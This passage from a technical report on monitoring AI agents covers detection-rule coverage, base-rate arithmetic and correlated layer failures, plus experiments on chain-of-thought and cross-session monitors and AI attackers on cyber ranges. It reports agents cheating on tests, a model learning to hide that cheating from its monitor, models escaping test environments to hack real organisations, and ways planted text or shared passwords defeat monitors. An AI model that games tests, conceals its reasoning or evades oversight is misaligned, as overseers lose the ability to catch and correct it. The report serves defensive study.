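The last column is probably closer to what a busy customer would notice, because analysts tend to leave low-rated alerts until last. The products rate their rules on different scales, so the column doesn't reliably show which product is better. Sigma, a free collection with many contributors, had rules for 79% of techniques, but its coverage also fell when the researchers removed the lower-rated rules.

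Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques to work out why, sometimes giving several reasons for one technique. For 21 of them, the known detection methods work badly, and MITRE warned of this in 14 of those cases. Thirteen target systems other than the machines that the products watch, such as cloud servers, and 8 take place on third parties' platforms. Nine depend on which software the customer uses. To reach full coverage, a vendor would therefore have to add rules that many customers would have good reason to turn off.

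These results partly support the host-sensor column in the earlier table of tactics. In seven of the eight tactics marked "most" there (counting the old Defense Evasion as Stealth), at least one product had a rule for 76% to 95% of the techniques. The eighth, Lateral Movement, reached only 56%. Coverage was lowest for Resource Development (29%), Reconnaissance (40%) and Exfiltration (44%), which the table marks "some" or "none". The table seems to rate Initial Access (78%) and Collection (71%) too low. The comparison is rough because Splunk and Elastic also take in network and cloud records.

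The technique labels on detection rules are unreliable. One Splunk rule carries six labels and so fills six cells of the matrix, while Carbon Black has 142 rules for one technique. The researchers also found 37 threats, each a piece of malware, a vulnerability or a group of attackers, that had rules in at least two products. The vendors often chose different but equally defensible labels for the same threat.

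This study's data is now four years old, and it covers the rules that vendors offer, which can differ from the rules that companies run. CardinalOps, which sells software for finding and fixing missing or broken detection rules, reported in 2025 that the company systems it examined had rules for 21% of ATT&CK techniques on average. It also found that 13% of the rules could never fire, for reasons such as a missing log field. Some of the missing rules may be for software that the companies don't use. The broken rules are harder to excuse, since a coverage map would normally show them as working.

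### How hard a rule is to evade

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has a method, *Summiting the Pyramid*, for scoring how robust an analytic is, meaning how much an attacker would have to change to avoid it. It has five levels:

1. The rule matches a value that the attacker can change at will, such as a file name or a network address.
2. It matches a feature of a tool that the attacker brings.
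3. It matches a feature of a tool that is already on the target's machine.
4. It matches behaviour common to some ways of carrying out the technique.
5. It matches behaviour that every way of carrying out the technique involves.

The method also scores the source of the data. An attacker can interfere with an application's own log more easily than with a record made in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

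Carbon Black's log-clearing rule would score low because it requires a particular file name. A Splunk rule for a remote-desktop tool does somewhat better because it also matches the original name stored inside the program file. Windows records an event when someone clears the security log, so a rule based on that event would catch clearing by several tools.

A higher-level rule, which matches a behaviour such as clearing logs, will usually raise more false alarms than one that matches a known attacker's tool, because administrators clear logs too.

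Rules at the bottom two levels will probably become outdated faster against AI agents, because an agent can easily write a new tool for each target. Rules at the upper levels should last longer. So far, CISA has seen attackers who use AI agents rely on the same techniques as before.

A team could apply the same scale to an agent log. A rule that matches the exact wording of a known prompt injection would be at the first level. A rule that flags an agent using a credential its task did not need would be much higher, but applying it would require judging what the task needed.

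### A thousand false alarms for ten attacks

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them malicious. A monitor catches 99% of the malicious actions (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

- Correct alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Precision, the share of alerts that are correct: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

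At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight hours each. Perfect recall would hardly change the precision. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to 0.001%. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 1999. Judging a monitor by its recall and false-positive rate alone, without considering how rare attacks are, is known as the base-rate fallacy.

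The company can make each alert more likely to be real by alerting a person only when a session reaches its third flag. Say the million actions come from 10,000 sessions of 100 actions each, and all ten malicious actions belong to one session. If the monitor's errors are independent of each other, about 950 harmless sessions a day will have at least one action flagged by mistake, but only about 46 will have two or more, and one or two will have three or more. The malicious session will almost certainly have at least three flags, so a person would have two or three sessions a day to check.

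In practice, grouping still helps, but less than this arithmetic suggests. A harmless but unusual task, such as rotating every password in a system, may set off the monitor thirty times in one session. An attacker can also spread the work over many sessions.

### Layers that fail together

A company with several kinds of monitor hopes that one will catch what another misses. Suppose the agent monitor misses 30% of attacks, the host sensors 40% and the network sensors 50%, and an alert from any one of them is enough. If their misses are independent, all three miss an attack with a probability of:

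0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%

Now suppose that in a tenth of cases a single failure disables all three, and that the original miss rates hold the rest of the time. The total becomes:

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.06) = 0.154, or about 15%

Adding a fourth layer with a 50% miss rate, subject to the same failure, would reduce this only to 12.7%, and no number of such layers could bring it below 10%. Cutting the shared failure from 10% of cases to 1% would lower the original three layers' combined miss rate to about 7%, so it is usually worth looking for shared failures before buying another product.

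In Virkud and colleagues' figures, 53 of the 191 techniques had no rule in any of the three products. If the products had left out techniques independently of each other, the number would have been about 21. The vendors favoured similar techniques and had trouble with the same ones, so a customer who buys a second host product gets less extra coverage than the separate percentages suggest.

Monitoring layers can fail together if they share a weakness. They may send their records to the same log store, so that one outage or intruder disables them all. An attacker who gains full control of a machine may be able to stop its host sensor and alter an agent log stored there. One administrator's password may control every monitor. A team may exempt the same approved agent in each layer. If language models read the alerts from all the layers, text planted by an attacker could mislead them all in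 the same way. All the alerts may also go to one queue, reviewed by the same tired analyst.

False alarms also add up. If each of the three layers wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, acting on an alert from any layer raises the false alarm rate to nearly 0.3%. Requiring all three to agree would remove nearly all false alarms if those alarms were independent, but it would catch only 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21% of attacks.

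### Joining records by identity, process and time

Correlation gives a team some of the benefit of agreement between layers without requiring it. The team looks for entries in different records that belong to the same activity, then raises the priority of an alert when records from another layer support it. The records must have something in common for the team to match them.

An agent's identity is the most convenient link between its records. In Microsoft's security tools, each managed agent has its own entry in the company directory, with owners, sign-in logs and a risk score. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) explains that this identity connects the agent's records across several Microsoft products. If the agent signs in to a cloud service as itself, the control-plane log can identify it. The link breaks when an agent uses an employee's account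 or someone else's key, because the log then shows the employee or the key's owner. The link is also missing for unregistered agents, which have no such identity.

On a single machine, the team can instead trace processes from the agent to the shell it started and then to the script the shell ran. Scheduled jobs break this chain, so Bao and colleagues labelled the files that an agent writes.

Timing is the weakest evidence for linking an agent's action to a later event. In the earlier example, an agent read a key twenty minutes before an unfamiliar machine used it. If the company's agents open 500 files containing keys each day, and its cloud accounts get 200 logins a day from unfamiliar addresses, each login would have an average of about seven such file reads in the twenty minutes before it. Matching by time alone would produce nearly 1,400 pairs a day, almost all of them coincidences.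 Nearly all the coincidences would disappear if the company also kept a list of which key is in which file and the cloud service recorded which key each login used.

The clocks have to agree too. A window of half a second is useless if two machines' clocks differ by three seconds.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a realistic key or password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The team leaves it where an intruder would look, perhaps in an old configuration file, and sets an alert for any attempt to log in with it. This largely avoids the base-rate problem, because a million harmless actions should include almost no such attempts.

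If each file contains a different decoy key, the alert also identifies which file the key came from, and the agent log shows which session opened it. The alert comes from the service that receives the login, so it works even when the attacker runs the agent and holds its log.

Alerting when a decoy key is used is better than alerting when it is read, because a coding agent may open dozens of configuration files for good reasons, and a host sensor would flag each one that contained a decoy. An agent may also try the key in good faith while repairing a deployment script. The company would need its agent log to tell that case from a hijacking, although an agent that tries any key it finds deserves attention anyway.

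Decoys don't detect intruders who never come across them. Someone who breaks in through faulty software and takes one database may not need a key. A careful attacker may also suspect that a key left in an obvious place is a trap. The lack of an alert is therefore weak evidence that there is no intruder.

### What the US agencies recommend

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the agencies' term for AI. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the advice followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,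 Meta and others disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites.

The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. Examples in NSA (2026) include contacting unauthorised systems, moving sensitive data and exploiting a vulnerability to get access. An agent hijacked by a planted prompt does not meet the definition because the agencies count it as instructed, though many of the same controls would limit the damage.

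On 30 November, CISA published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert for organisations attacked with software, such as ARTEX and PentAGI, that uses AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. CISA has responded to many such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It has found that these frameworks let attackers work faster and attack more organisations.

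The table shows which layer each main measure relies on. The agencies do not sort the measures this way, and some of the assignments are judgement calls.

| Measure | Issued by | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents only the access their task needs | NIST, NSA and CISA | Permissions in identity and cloud services |
| Use each test environment once, and limit communication between agents | NIST, NSA and CISA | Host and network controls |
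| State the limits of the task in the agent's instructions | NIST, NSA and CISA | The agent's compliance, which a monitor can check in the agent log |
| Restrict ways to persist, copy model weights or run a model unmonitored | NIST, NSA and CISA | Host and network controls |
| Allow only listed network destinations, through a monitored gateway | NIST, NSA and CISA | A network control that also keeps a record |
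| Be able to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly | NIST, NSA and CISA | An alert from any layer, then host, network or identity controls |
| Set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders | NIST, NSA and CISA | The target's own records |
| Patch software and expose fewer systems to the internet | CISA | Host and network controls |
| Require a login method that resists phishing | CISA | The identity service |
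| Divide the network into separate segments | CISA | Network controls |
| Copy logs to a separate platform and protect them from tampering | CISA | Host, network and control-plane records |
| Look for bursts of activity and disabled security tools | CISA | Mainly host sensors, with network and control-plane records for bursts |
| Look for unusual outgoing traffic | CISA | Network sensors |
| Name people who may carry out preapproved containment actions | CISA | Host, network or identity controls, and someone on duty |
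| Practise preserving disk images, files and memory | CISA | The affected machines |

None of CISA's measures for targets needs the attacker's agent log, which fits the prediction that targets will detect outside attackers from their other records. The attackers' speed may help. Zorz (2026) observes in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that attackers using these frameworks trade stealth for speed, and an agent that tries hundreds of entry points in a minute is easier to notice than a patient human. But speed also leaves targets less time to respond, which is a good reason to approve containment actions in advance.

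The October practices include monitoring agents, but the agencies warn against relying solely on AI systems to do it, according to Johnson. They also want monitoring tools outside the test environment, and protection for the agent software, the host and the network. Industry practice falls short of this. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. The volume of false alarms makes that reliance understandable, but an AI monitor is not a substitute for a network rule that blocks the connection.

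Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies ask operators to accept reports from outsiders and to coordinate with affected parties, but both measures are voluntary, and a target can report an intrusion only after noticing it and working out whose agent was responsible. CISA's alert helps targets notice intrusions, but finding the operator is harder because the target's records may contain little more than an address and a stolen account.

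## Controlled experiments on agent monitors and on defended networks

Researchers can measure how much a monitor misses only by running attacks they already know about and counting how many it catches. In some experiments, the monitor reads the logs of misbehaving agents. In others, an AI attacks a simulated network, sometimes with a defender present. Few experiments test both an agent monitor and a host or network sensor on the same attack, so the evidence is better on how each layer performs alone than on which performs better.

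### Reasoning monitors and action monitors

A reasoning model writes out its thinking, called its chain of thought, before it acts. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) reports an experiment on how much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought. The monitored model was still in training and of the same class as o1 and o3-mini. It received partly written software and had to make all of the automated tests pass. Sometimes it cheated, for example by making the software skip the tests.

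GPT-4o, which has no chain of thought of its own, served as the monitor. One version read only the agent's actions, such as commands and code changes, while the other also read its chain of thought. The version that read the chain of thought caught far more of the cheating and missed almost nothing that the actions-only monitor caught. The agent often stated its plan outright in its chain of thought, with phrases like "Let's hack". OpenAI expected the gap to widen as agents' work became more complex, because a planted bug is hard to find in 10,000 lines of new code.

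The experiment shows what a monitor gains from seeing an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, but not whether reasoning alone would be enough. It also concerned cheating on tests, so the result might not carry over to intrusions. A monitor that sees only actions may do better against an intruder, because a network scan is suspicious in itself in a way that one edit among thousands is not. But an authorised security test and a real attack can use identical commands, and then only the instructions and the reasoning distinguish them.

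OpenAI also tried training the agent not to think about cheating by lowering its reward whenever a monitor flagged its chain of thought. The agent cheated less, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. The monitor here read only the reasoning, so one that also read the actions might have caught more.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) again found that reading an agent's reasoning can be far more effective than reading its actions and outputs alone. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes the three kinds of test behind this work. Some change the agent's input and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the agent. Others check whether the monitor can find a valid route to a correct answer. The rest, which are the closest to detecting an attack, check whether the monitor can spot a behaviour that researchers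 have labelled separately, such as cheating on an impossible coding task.

More recent results give less reason to rely on the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found monitoring failures in cases where the model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer. This suggests that a model may not reveal what it is doing even when the task is too difficult to do without written reasoning.

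*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times, which adds computation that never appears as text. Monitors had to tell whether a cue in the question had swayed the model. Those that read only the final answer did much worse than those that read the reasoning. For one small model, the answer-only monitors did even worse on some tasks as the number of loops rose. In several examples, the model's answers had become shorter and no longer mentioned the cue. This is weak evidence about agents, because an agent has to issue a command for it to take effect, whereas an answer can leave out its reasons.

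Some of these concerns already apply to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. An earlier OpenAI study found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when they knew they were being monitored. Forkast reports that the score for this ability rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. It also reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that resembles the looped models and makes its reasoning less legible. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation on a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use Astra's chain of thought.

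The large advantage that OpenAI measured in 2025 may therefore be smaller for newer models. Operators of those models have more reason to check actions against host and network records. None of these tests involved an intrusion, although OpenAI has run monitors retrospectively on transcripts from its 2026 incident.

### Linking sessions across accounts

A monitor that reads one session at a time can miss an attack whose parts look harmless on their own. Anthropic identified the September 2025 espionage campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that combines evidence across sessions automatically as requests arrive.

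1. An ordinary monitor reads each request with its session so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. A second program turns the same text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar vectors.
3. The system compares the vector with the centre of each existing cluster of requests. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
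4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries, without duplicates.
5. If the request is suspicious enough, or the cluster has built up enough evidence from other sessions, a language model reads the evidence together and decides whether to refuse the request.

In the fifth step, the system adds up the cluster's highest scores. Suppose a single request needs a score of 0.8 to trigger a review, and a cluster needs five scores that add up to at least 2. Five sessions scoring 0.45 each would not trigger a review individually, but their total of 2.25 would. The reviewing model's instructions give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

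Clustering reduces computation because the system compares each request with a limited number of cluster centres, not with every earlier session. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor. The others had to wait for the reviewing model.

The researchers hid 50 attack tasks in ordinary traffic from coding and web agents and repeated the test five times with different traffic. The tasks came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which the attacker proves a break-in by finding a hidden piece of text. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

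| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single-session | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-session | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single-session | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-session | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-session | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-session | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The cross-session monitor also caught attacks sooner. By one measure of the slowest cases, it detected an attack after 25.4 harmful turns, compared with 37.2 for the single-session monitor.

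Brown and colleagues also labelled how far attacks had progressed when the single-session monitor caught them. On average, it caught attacks contained in one session while they were still gaining access, but attacks spread over many sessions could essentially complete the whole exploit before it caught them. The cross-session monitor flagged misuse before it reached the most harmful stages, but the researchers report most of that improvement in turns, which are hard to translate into ATT&CK tactics.

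The false alarms would be a serious problem for a provider. One test stream contained 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones. Refusing 4.30% of the harmless ones would block about 1,170 conversations. Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and the monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. A provider might do better to use such a monitor to choose accounts to investigate than to refuse requests.

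Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. In 644 sessions they planted text intended to mislead the reviewing model, the risk Brömme warned of. The monitor caught 528 of these (82%). It also caught ordinary attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, because people reused variants of the same attempt under different accounts. The researchers say a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

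Only a provider can run this kind of monitor across many customers, so it is most useful when an attacker runs agents on a provider's model. It would be of little use to a target, and of no use against an attacker who runs a model privately. OpenAI says that for Astra it has made its safeguards better at using context from several conversations.

### Joining the agent log to the machine's own record

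A cross-session monitor reads many conversations but does not record what happens on the customer's machine. AgentSight, a tool from Zheng and colleagues, joins records of the conversations with records of activity on the machine. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, so the operator does not have to change the agent's software.

In its one attack trial, the hidden prompt described stealing the system file as a step in building the software, so someone reading only the agent log would have seen a plausible build command.

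AgentSight slowed three ordinary coding jobs by 0.4% to 4.9%, or 2.9% on average. Its other two case studies involved faults rather than attacks. In one, an agent kept repeating a failed search, and in the other, six agents delayed each other by working on the same files. Joining the records worked in one attack trial, but the researchers did not measure how many attacks AgentSight would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm.

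Bao and colleagues tested their file labels on two attacks that AgentSight's method cannot link to their origin. One was the scheduled job. In the other, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into a file that agents read when they start work. A later session received an ordinary request and ran the planted command. Their tool connected the two sessions through the file.

Brown and colleagues' system connects sessions with similar contents, but a session that plants an instruction may have little in common with the session that later obeys it. The shared file still connects the two, though only someone with access to the machine can see it.

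### Checking for steps that should have happened

AgentSight starts from events that occurred, while Brömme's design also checks for events that should have occurred. The operator lists these expected events in advance, specifying who should carry out each one, what makes it due, its deadline and which sources have to record it. Once an expectation falls due, the monitor marks it "observed" if a valid record matches it, or "violated" if reliable records show that something contrary to the expectation happened. If a record is missing, the monitor marks the expectation "unobserved" if the required sources were working and "unknown" if they were not. It also uses "unknown" when a match is unclear.

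Suppose an agent reads an outside document and then uses a privileged tool. The rules require a policy check, a risk assessment and a person's approval beforehand, and a verification afterwards. Records confirm the policy check and the verification. The risk-assessment log was down at the time. The approval system was working but has no entry. The design divides the number of expectations observed by the number due:

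2 ÷ 4 = 0.5

The score does not distinguish between the missing approval, which should be checked immediately, and the missing risk assessment, which may just be due to a broken log. Brömme therefore reports the states separately and does not treat the ratio as proof that a record is complete.

In this example, the agent log would contain a successful tool call and a host sensor would record an ordinary process. Only a comparison with the rule would reveal the missing approval. Similar wording is not enough to attribute the action to the document, because the design also requires at least an identifiable source, evidence that the content reached the agent, and timing that fits.

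Brömme has not tested the design. In a draft dated September 2026, Brömme proposes injecting skipped approvals, unauthorised contacts and tampered records into realistic workflows, then measuring recall, false alarms and delay. Until someone runs that test, the design is best treated as a way to organise evidence. It would probably work best where companies already have firm procedures, such as approvals for changes to live systems. It would miss a harmful action that no rule covers, and it gives no assurance if an attacker controls the agent, all the records and the rules.

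### Ranges without defenders

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attack and defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far. Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in, and its security controls are stronger than those of The Last Ones, the small company network that an AI model first completed in April.

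GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

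These results show how well the models attack, but not whether a defender would have noticed. Nobody is there to disconnect a machine, so a noisy break-in counts as much as a quiet one. Even if a range records alerts, it needs realistic everyday activity to show how many of them would be false.

A competent team could respond within five hours if something raised an alert early. We cannot tell from the number of successful runs whether anything would have. The concern is still reasonable, and Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

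Skill at attacking and skill at avoiding detection may improve at different rates. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* scores them separately. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion. If that pattern holds in real networks, the newer model is a more capable attacker but not much harder to detect.

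### Ranges with AI defenders

Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, has run two sets of experiments with defenders present. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent's attacks on the same networks with and without an AI defender.

| Network | Without a defender | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Two test networks, of 6 and 30 machines | The attacker found all the hidden flags | With the best defensive arrangement, it found none |
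| Military exercise | The attacker took all 16 machines | It took none |
| Company exercise | The attacker took 11 of 13 machines | It took 45% fewer and progressed a third as fast |

The defenders changed settings and blocked attacks as well as monitoring for them, so the comparison measures defence as a whole rather than detection alone. On the company network, a small defender model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times sooner than Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model from Anthropic. It still lost 11 of the 13 machines, as many as were lost with no defender, because it failed to change existing passwords and locked itself out.

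*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) recorded when defenders first noticed an intrusion and what alerted them. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked in 20 runs of about six hours each, imitating one of five state-linked hacking groups in each run. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, and had 30 minutes to prepare. It could use Wazuh, which collects records from machines and raises alerts, and Velociraptor, which lets a security team inspect and control machines remotely.

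| Network and defender | Runs detected | Runs undetected | Runs without a detection result | Time to detection | Machines lost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, Opus 4.6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 21 minutes to 2 hours | 2–8 |
| Company, alias2-mini | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 minutes to 2 hours | 6–12 |
| Military, Opus 4.6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10–90 minutes | 0 |
| Military, alias2-mini | 1 | 1 | 3 | 16 minutes | 0–2 |

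The defenders detected 13 of the 20 attacks, in a median time of about 30 minutes. The paper's text mentions three undetected attacks, but its detailed results list four.

The specific triggers reported in the results nearly always belong to an early stage of the attack. Failed logins or password guessing revealed six of the 13 attacks, in one case together with network scanning, and port scanning revealed a seventh. The other six triggers were general Wazuh alerts, monitoring scripts and traffic analysis, which cannot be confidently assigned to a stage. In ATT&CK terms, most of the identifiable alerts came from Credential Access, Discovery or Reconnaissance aimed at the target's own systems.

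This supports part of the theoretical table, which rated host sensors "most" for Credential Access and Discovery. It also fits the prediction that targets will detect outside attackers from their own records, since the defenders never had the attacker's agent log. But in one run on the military network, the defender never noticed the attacker making more than 80,000 password guesses.

Later stages could be much harder to detect. In 8 of the 10 runs on the company network, the attacker used existing passwords to take over Velociraptor, the defenders' own tool. It could then send commands that network monitoring could not distinguish from normal administration. The layers failed together because one unchanged password let the attacker use a security tool to control the machines it protected.

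Preventive controls clearly mattered more here than the speed of detection. The fastest detection took 8 minutes, but the attacker in that run still went on to take all 12 machines. On the military network, barriers between segments confined nearly every attacker to the edge, even when the defender took 90 minutes to notice or never did. Balassone and colleagues concluded that network layout decided who won, and that changing preset passwords in advance was the most effective thing a defender did. The study used only two networks, so the effect of layout is hard to separate from the effects of their other differences.

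The attackers made detection fairly easy because none disguised its traffic or erased its traces in the usual ways, even when imitating groups known for doing so. The researchers did not measure false alarms, and both networks contained leftovers from earlier simulated intrusions. All the attacks used one model and one set of agent software. The company also makes alias2-mini, and the ranges' supplier took part in the research, though the results are hardly favorable to the product.

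### A comparison with human attackers

Unlike the AI ranges, CISA's two red-team exercises involved real security teams doing their normal work. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how CISA attacked two organisations at the same time with the same methods. One provided government services and the other ran water and wastewater systems.

One security team detected the first malicious program and disconnected affected machines after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. The other never responded, because it missed the real alerts among thousands of false alarms. The attackers read that team's email to check whether they had been noticed. Yet in both organisations, the attackers took over the whole Windows domain, the system that controls users and machines, and reached the most sensitive systems.

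The attackers were human, so the exercises cannot show how fast a team would catch an AI agent. But they show how much detection rates can vary between organisations facing the same attack. A percentage from one simulated network is therefore a poor guide to how another organisation would do. As in the AI ranges, quick detection helped less than one might expect when other weaknesses remained.

### Replaying recorded attacks

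A replay test measures detection separately from response. Researchers record the data from host sensors, network sensors and control-plane logs during an agent's intrusion. They then run several sets of detection rules over the same recording and note which alert fires first and at what stage of the intrusion. To measure the false-alarm rate, they run the rules over recordings of ordinary working days.

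Brown and colleagues did something similar with agent logs by replaying traffic at different alert thresholds. *Attestation is All You Need* used recorded traces of its four attacks. The 20 runs in *Synthetic APTs* would make a larger test set for host and network rules if they included full sensor records and realistic harmless background activity.

A recorded attacker cannot react, however. If a defender blocks an address twenty minutes into a live attack, the agent may try another route, while a recording continues unchanged. A replay can therefore show when a defender could have known about an attack, but testing whether that knowledge would have been enough to stop it requires a live exercise.

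## What monitors in daily use report

Outside an experiment, nobody has a full list of the attacks, so figures from monitors in daily use include only the ones that somebody caught. In 2026, Anthropic published a study of accounts it had banned, two security companies sorted alerts that AI tools had set off on their customers' systems, and OpenAI described how it monitors its own agents.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

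*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The study excludes other accounts banned during that year because Anthropic did not know enough about their activity to classify it.

The researchers summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. They observed 13,873 actions, nearly 17 per account, across 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in that version. An account can appear in several rows of the table below.

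| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Defense evasion of any kind | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Taking data from a local machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or getting around security tools | about 55% |
| Injecting code into legitimate programs | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of the observed actions were preparation. Privilege escalation, lateral movement, exfiltration and impact together made up only 8.7% of them, with lateral movement alone at 0.7%, or about 100 actions.

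The row for data theft looks out of place because attackers normally steal data late in an intrusion. Requests to write a data-stealing program are probably labeled as data theft even if nobody ever runs the program. If so, the table shows what people wanted Claude's help with rather than how far their attacks got.

### The risk score and the change over the year

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points are for the threat the person poses, including their intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more are for how much the model and interface could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 are for the actual or potential consequences.

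The average score was 46.8. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, and no other technique predicted a high score as well. Some of that link may come from how the score is calculated, because Anthropic's safety classifiers supply part of it and may well rate activity inside a victim's network as more serious.

Skill and the number of techniques each correlated only weakly with the risk score (below 0.3, with skill left out of the score when it was the factor being compared). The least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The September 2025 espionage campaign scored the full 100 with 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues think the campaign stood out because its operators had built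 software that let Claude chain the stages together by itself. ATT&CK has no entry for that, so a security team that only counts techniques would underrate such an attacker.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become much more dangerous, but their techniques changed less than their scores. Account discovery (finding out what accounts exist on a compromised system) rose by 8.9%, and automated exfiltration rose by 6.2%. Developing malware and other attack tools fell by 12%, and phishing (using deceptive messages to get access) fell by 8.6%. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Guru and colleagues call the shift in techniques "subtle", although Anthropic's shorter summary emphasizes it more.

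Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The scoring method may also contribute. The score includes the model's capacity to help, so the same request could score higher when someone sends it to a newer, more capable Claude model.

### What banned accounts can and cannot show

The study shows that a provider can detect activity at every stage of an attack, including stages the target cannot observe. For example, two-thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's sample were used to write malware, which belongs to Resource Development, one of the three tactics that Expel called structural zeros. This supports the prediction that providers will sometimes detect preparation that targets miss.

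The low figure for lateral movement does not show how often providers detect it. Nobody knows how many malicious accounts Anthropic missed, and it probably missed more at some stages of an attack than at others. A request for ransomware is fairly easy to recognise, but a request to log in to a second server looks like an administrator's daily work, so the figure may be low partly because lateral movement is harder for Anthropic's monitors to detect. Another bias raises the figure, because someone who runs Claude Code inside a victim's network leaves a long record of tool calls, which makes that account more likely to have enough detail for the study. The published figures do not show which effect is larger.

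The sample also contains little about what happened to the targets. A provider can record that someone asked for a password-stealing program and received one, but it doesn't learn whether anyone used the program or whether it worked unless the person comes back with questions or runs it through Claude. Someone who prepares with Claude may also carry out the intrusion by hand or with another company's model.

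Without the total number of accounts, the study cannot give a base rate either. Its 832 accounts could come from a population where one user in a thousand is an attacker, or one in a million. The study also counts each account as one actor, whereas Brown and colleagues tested their cross-session monitor on attacks divided among many accounts. A group that split an attack across ten accounts might appear in Anthropic's figures as ten actors, each carrying out only part of the attack.

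The sample also probably includes almost no hijackings, even though they are in theory close to the best case for an agent monitor. The sample consists of banned accounts, and when an outsider hijacks a company's agent, the account belongs to an honest customer whom Anthropic would have little reason to ban.

### A flood of alerts at the companies that use agents

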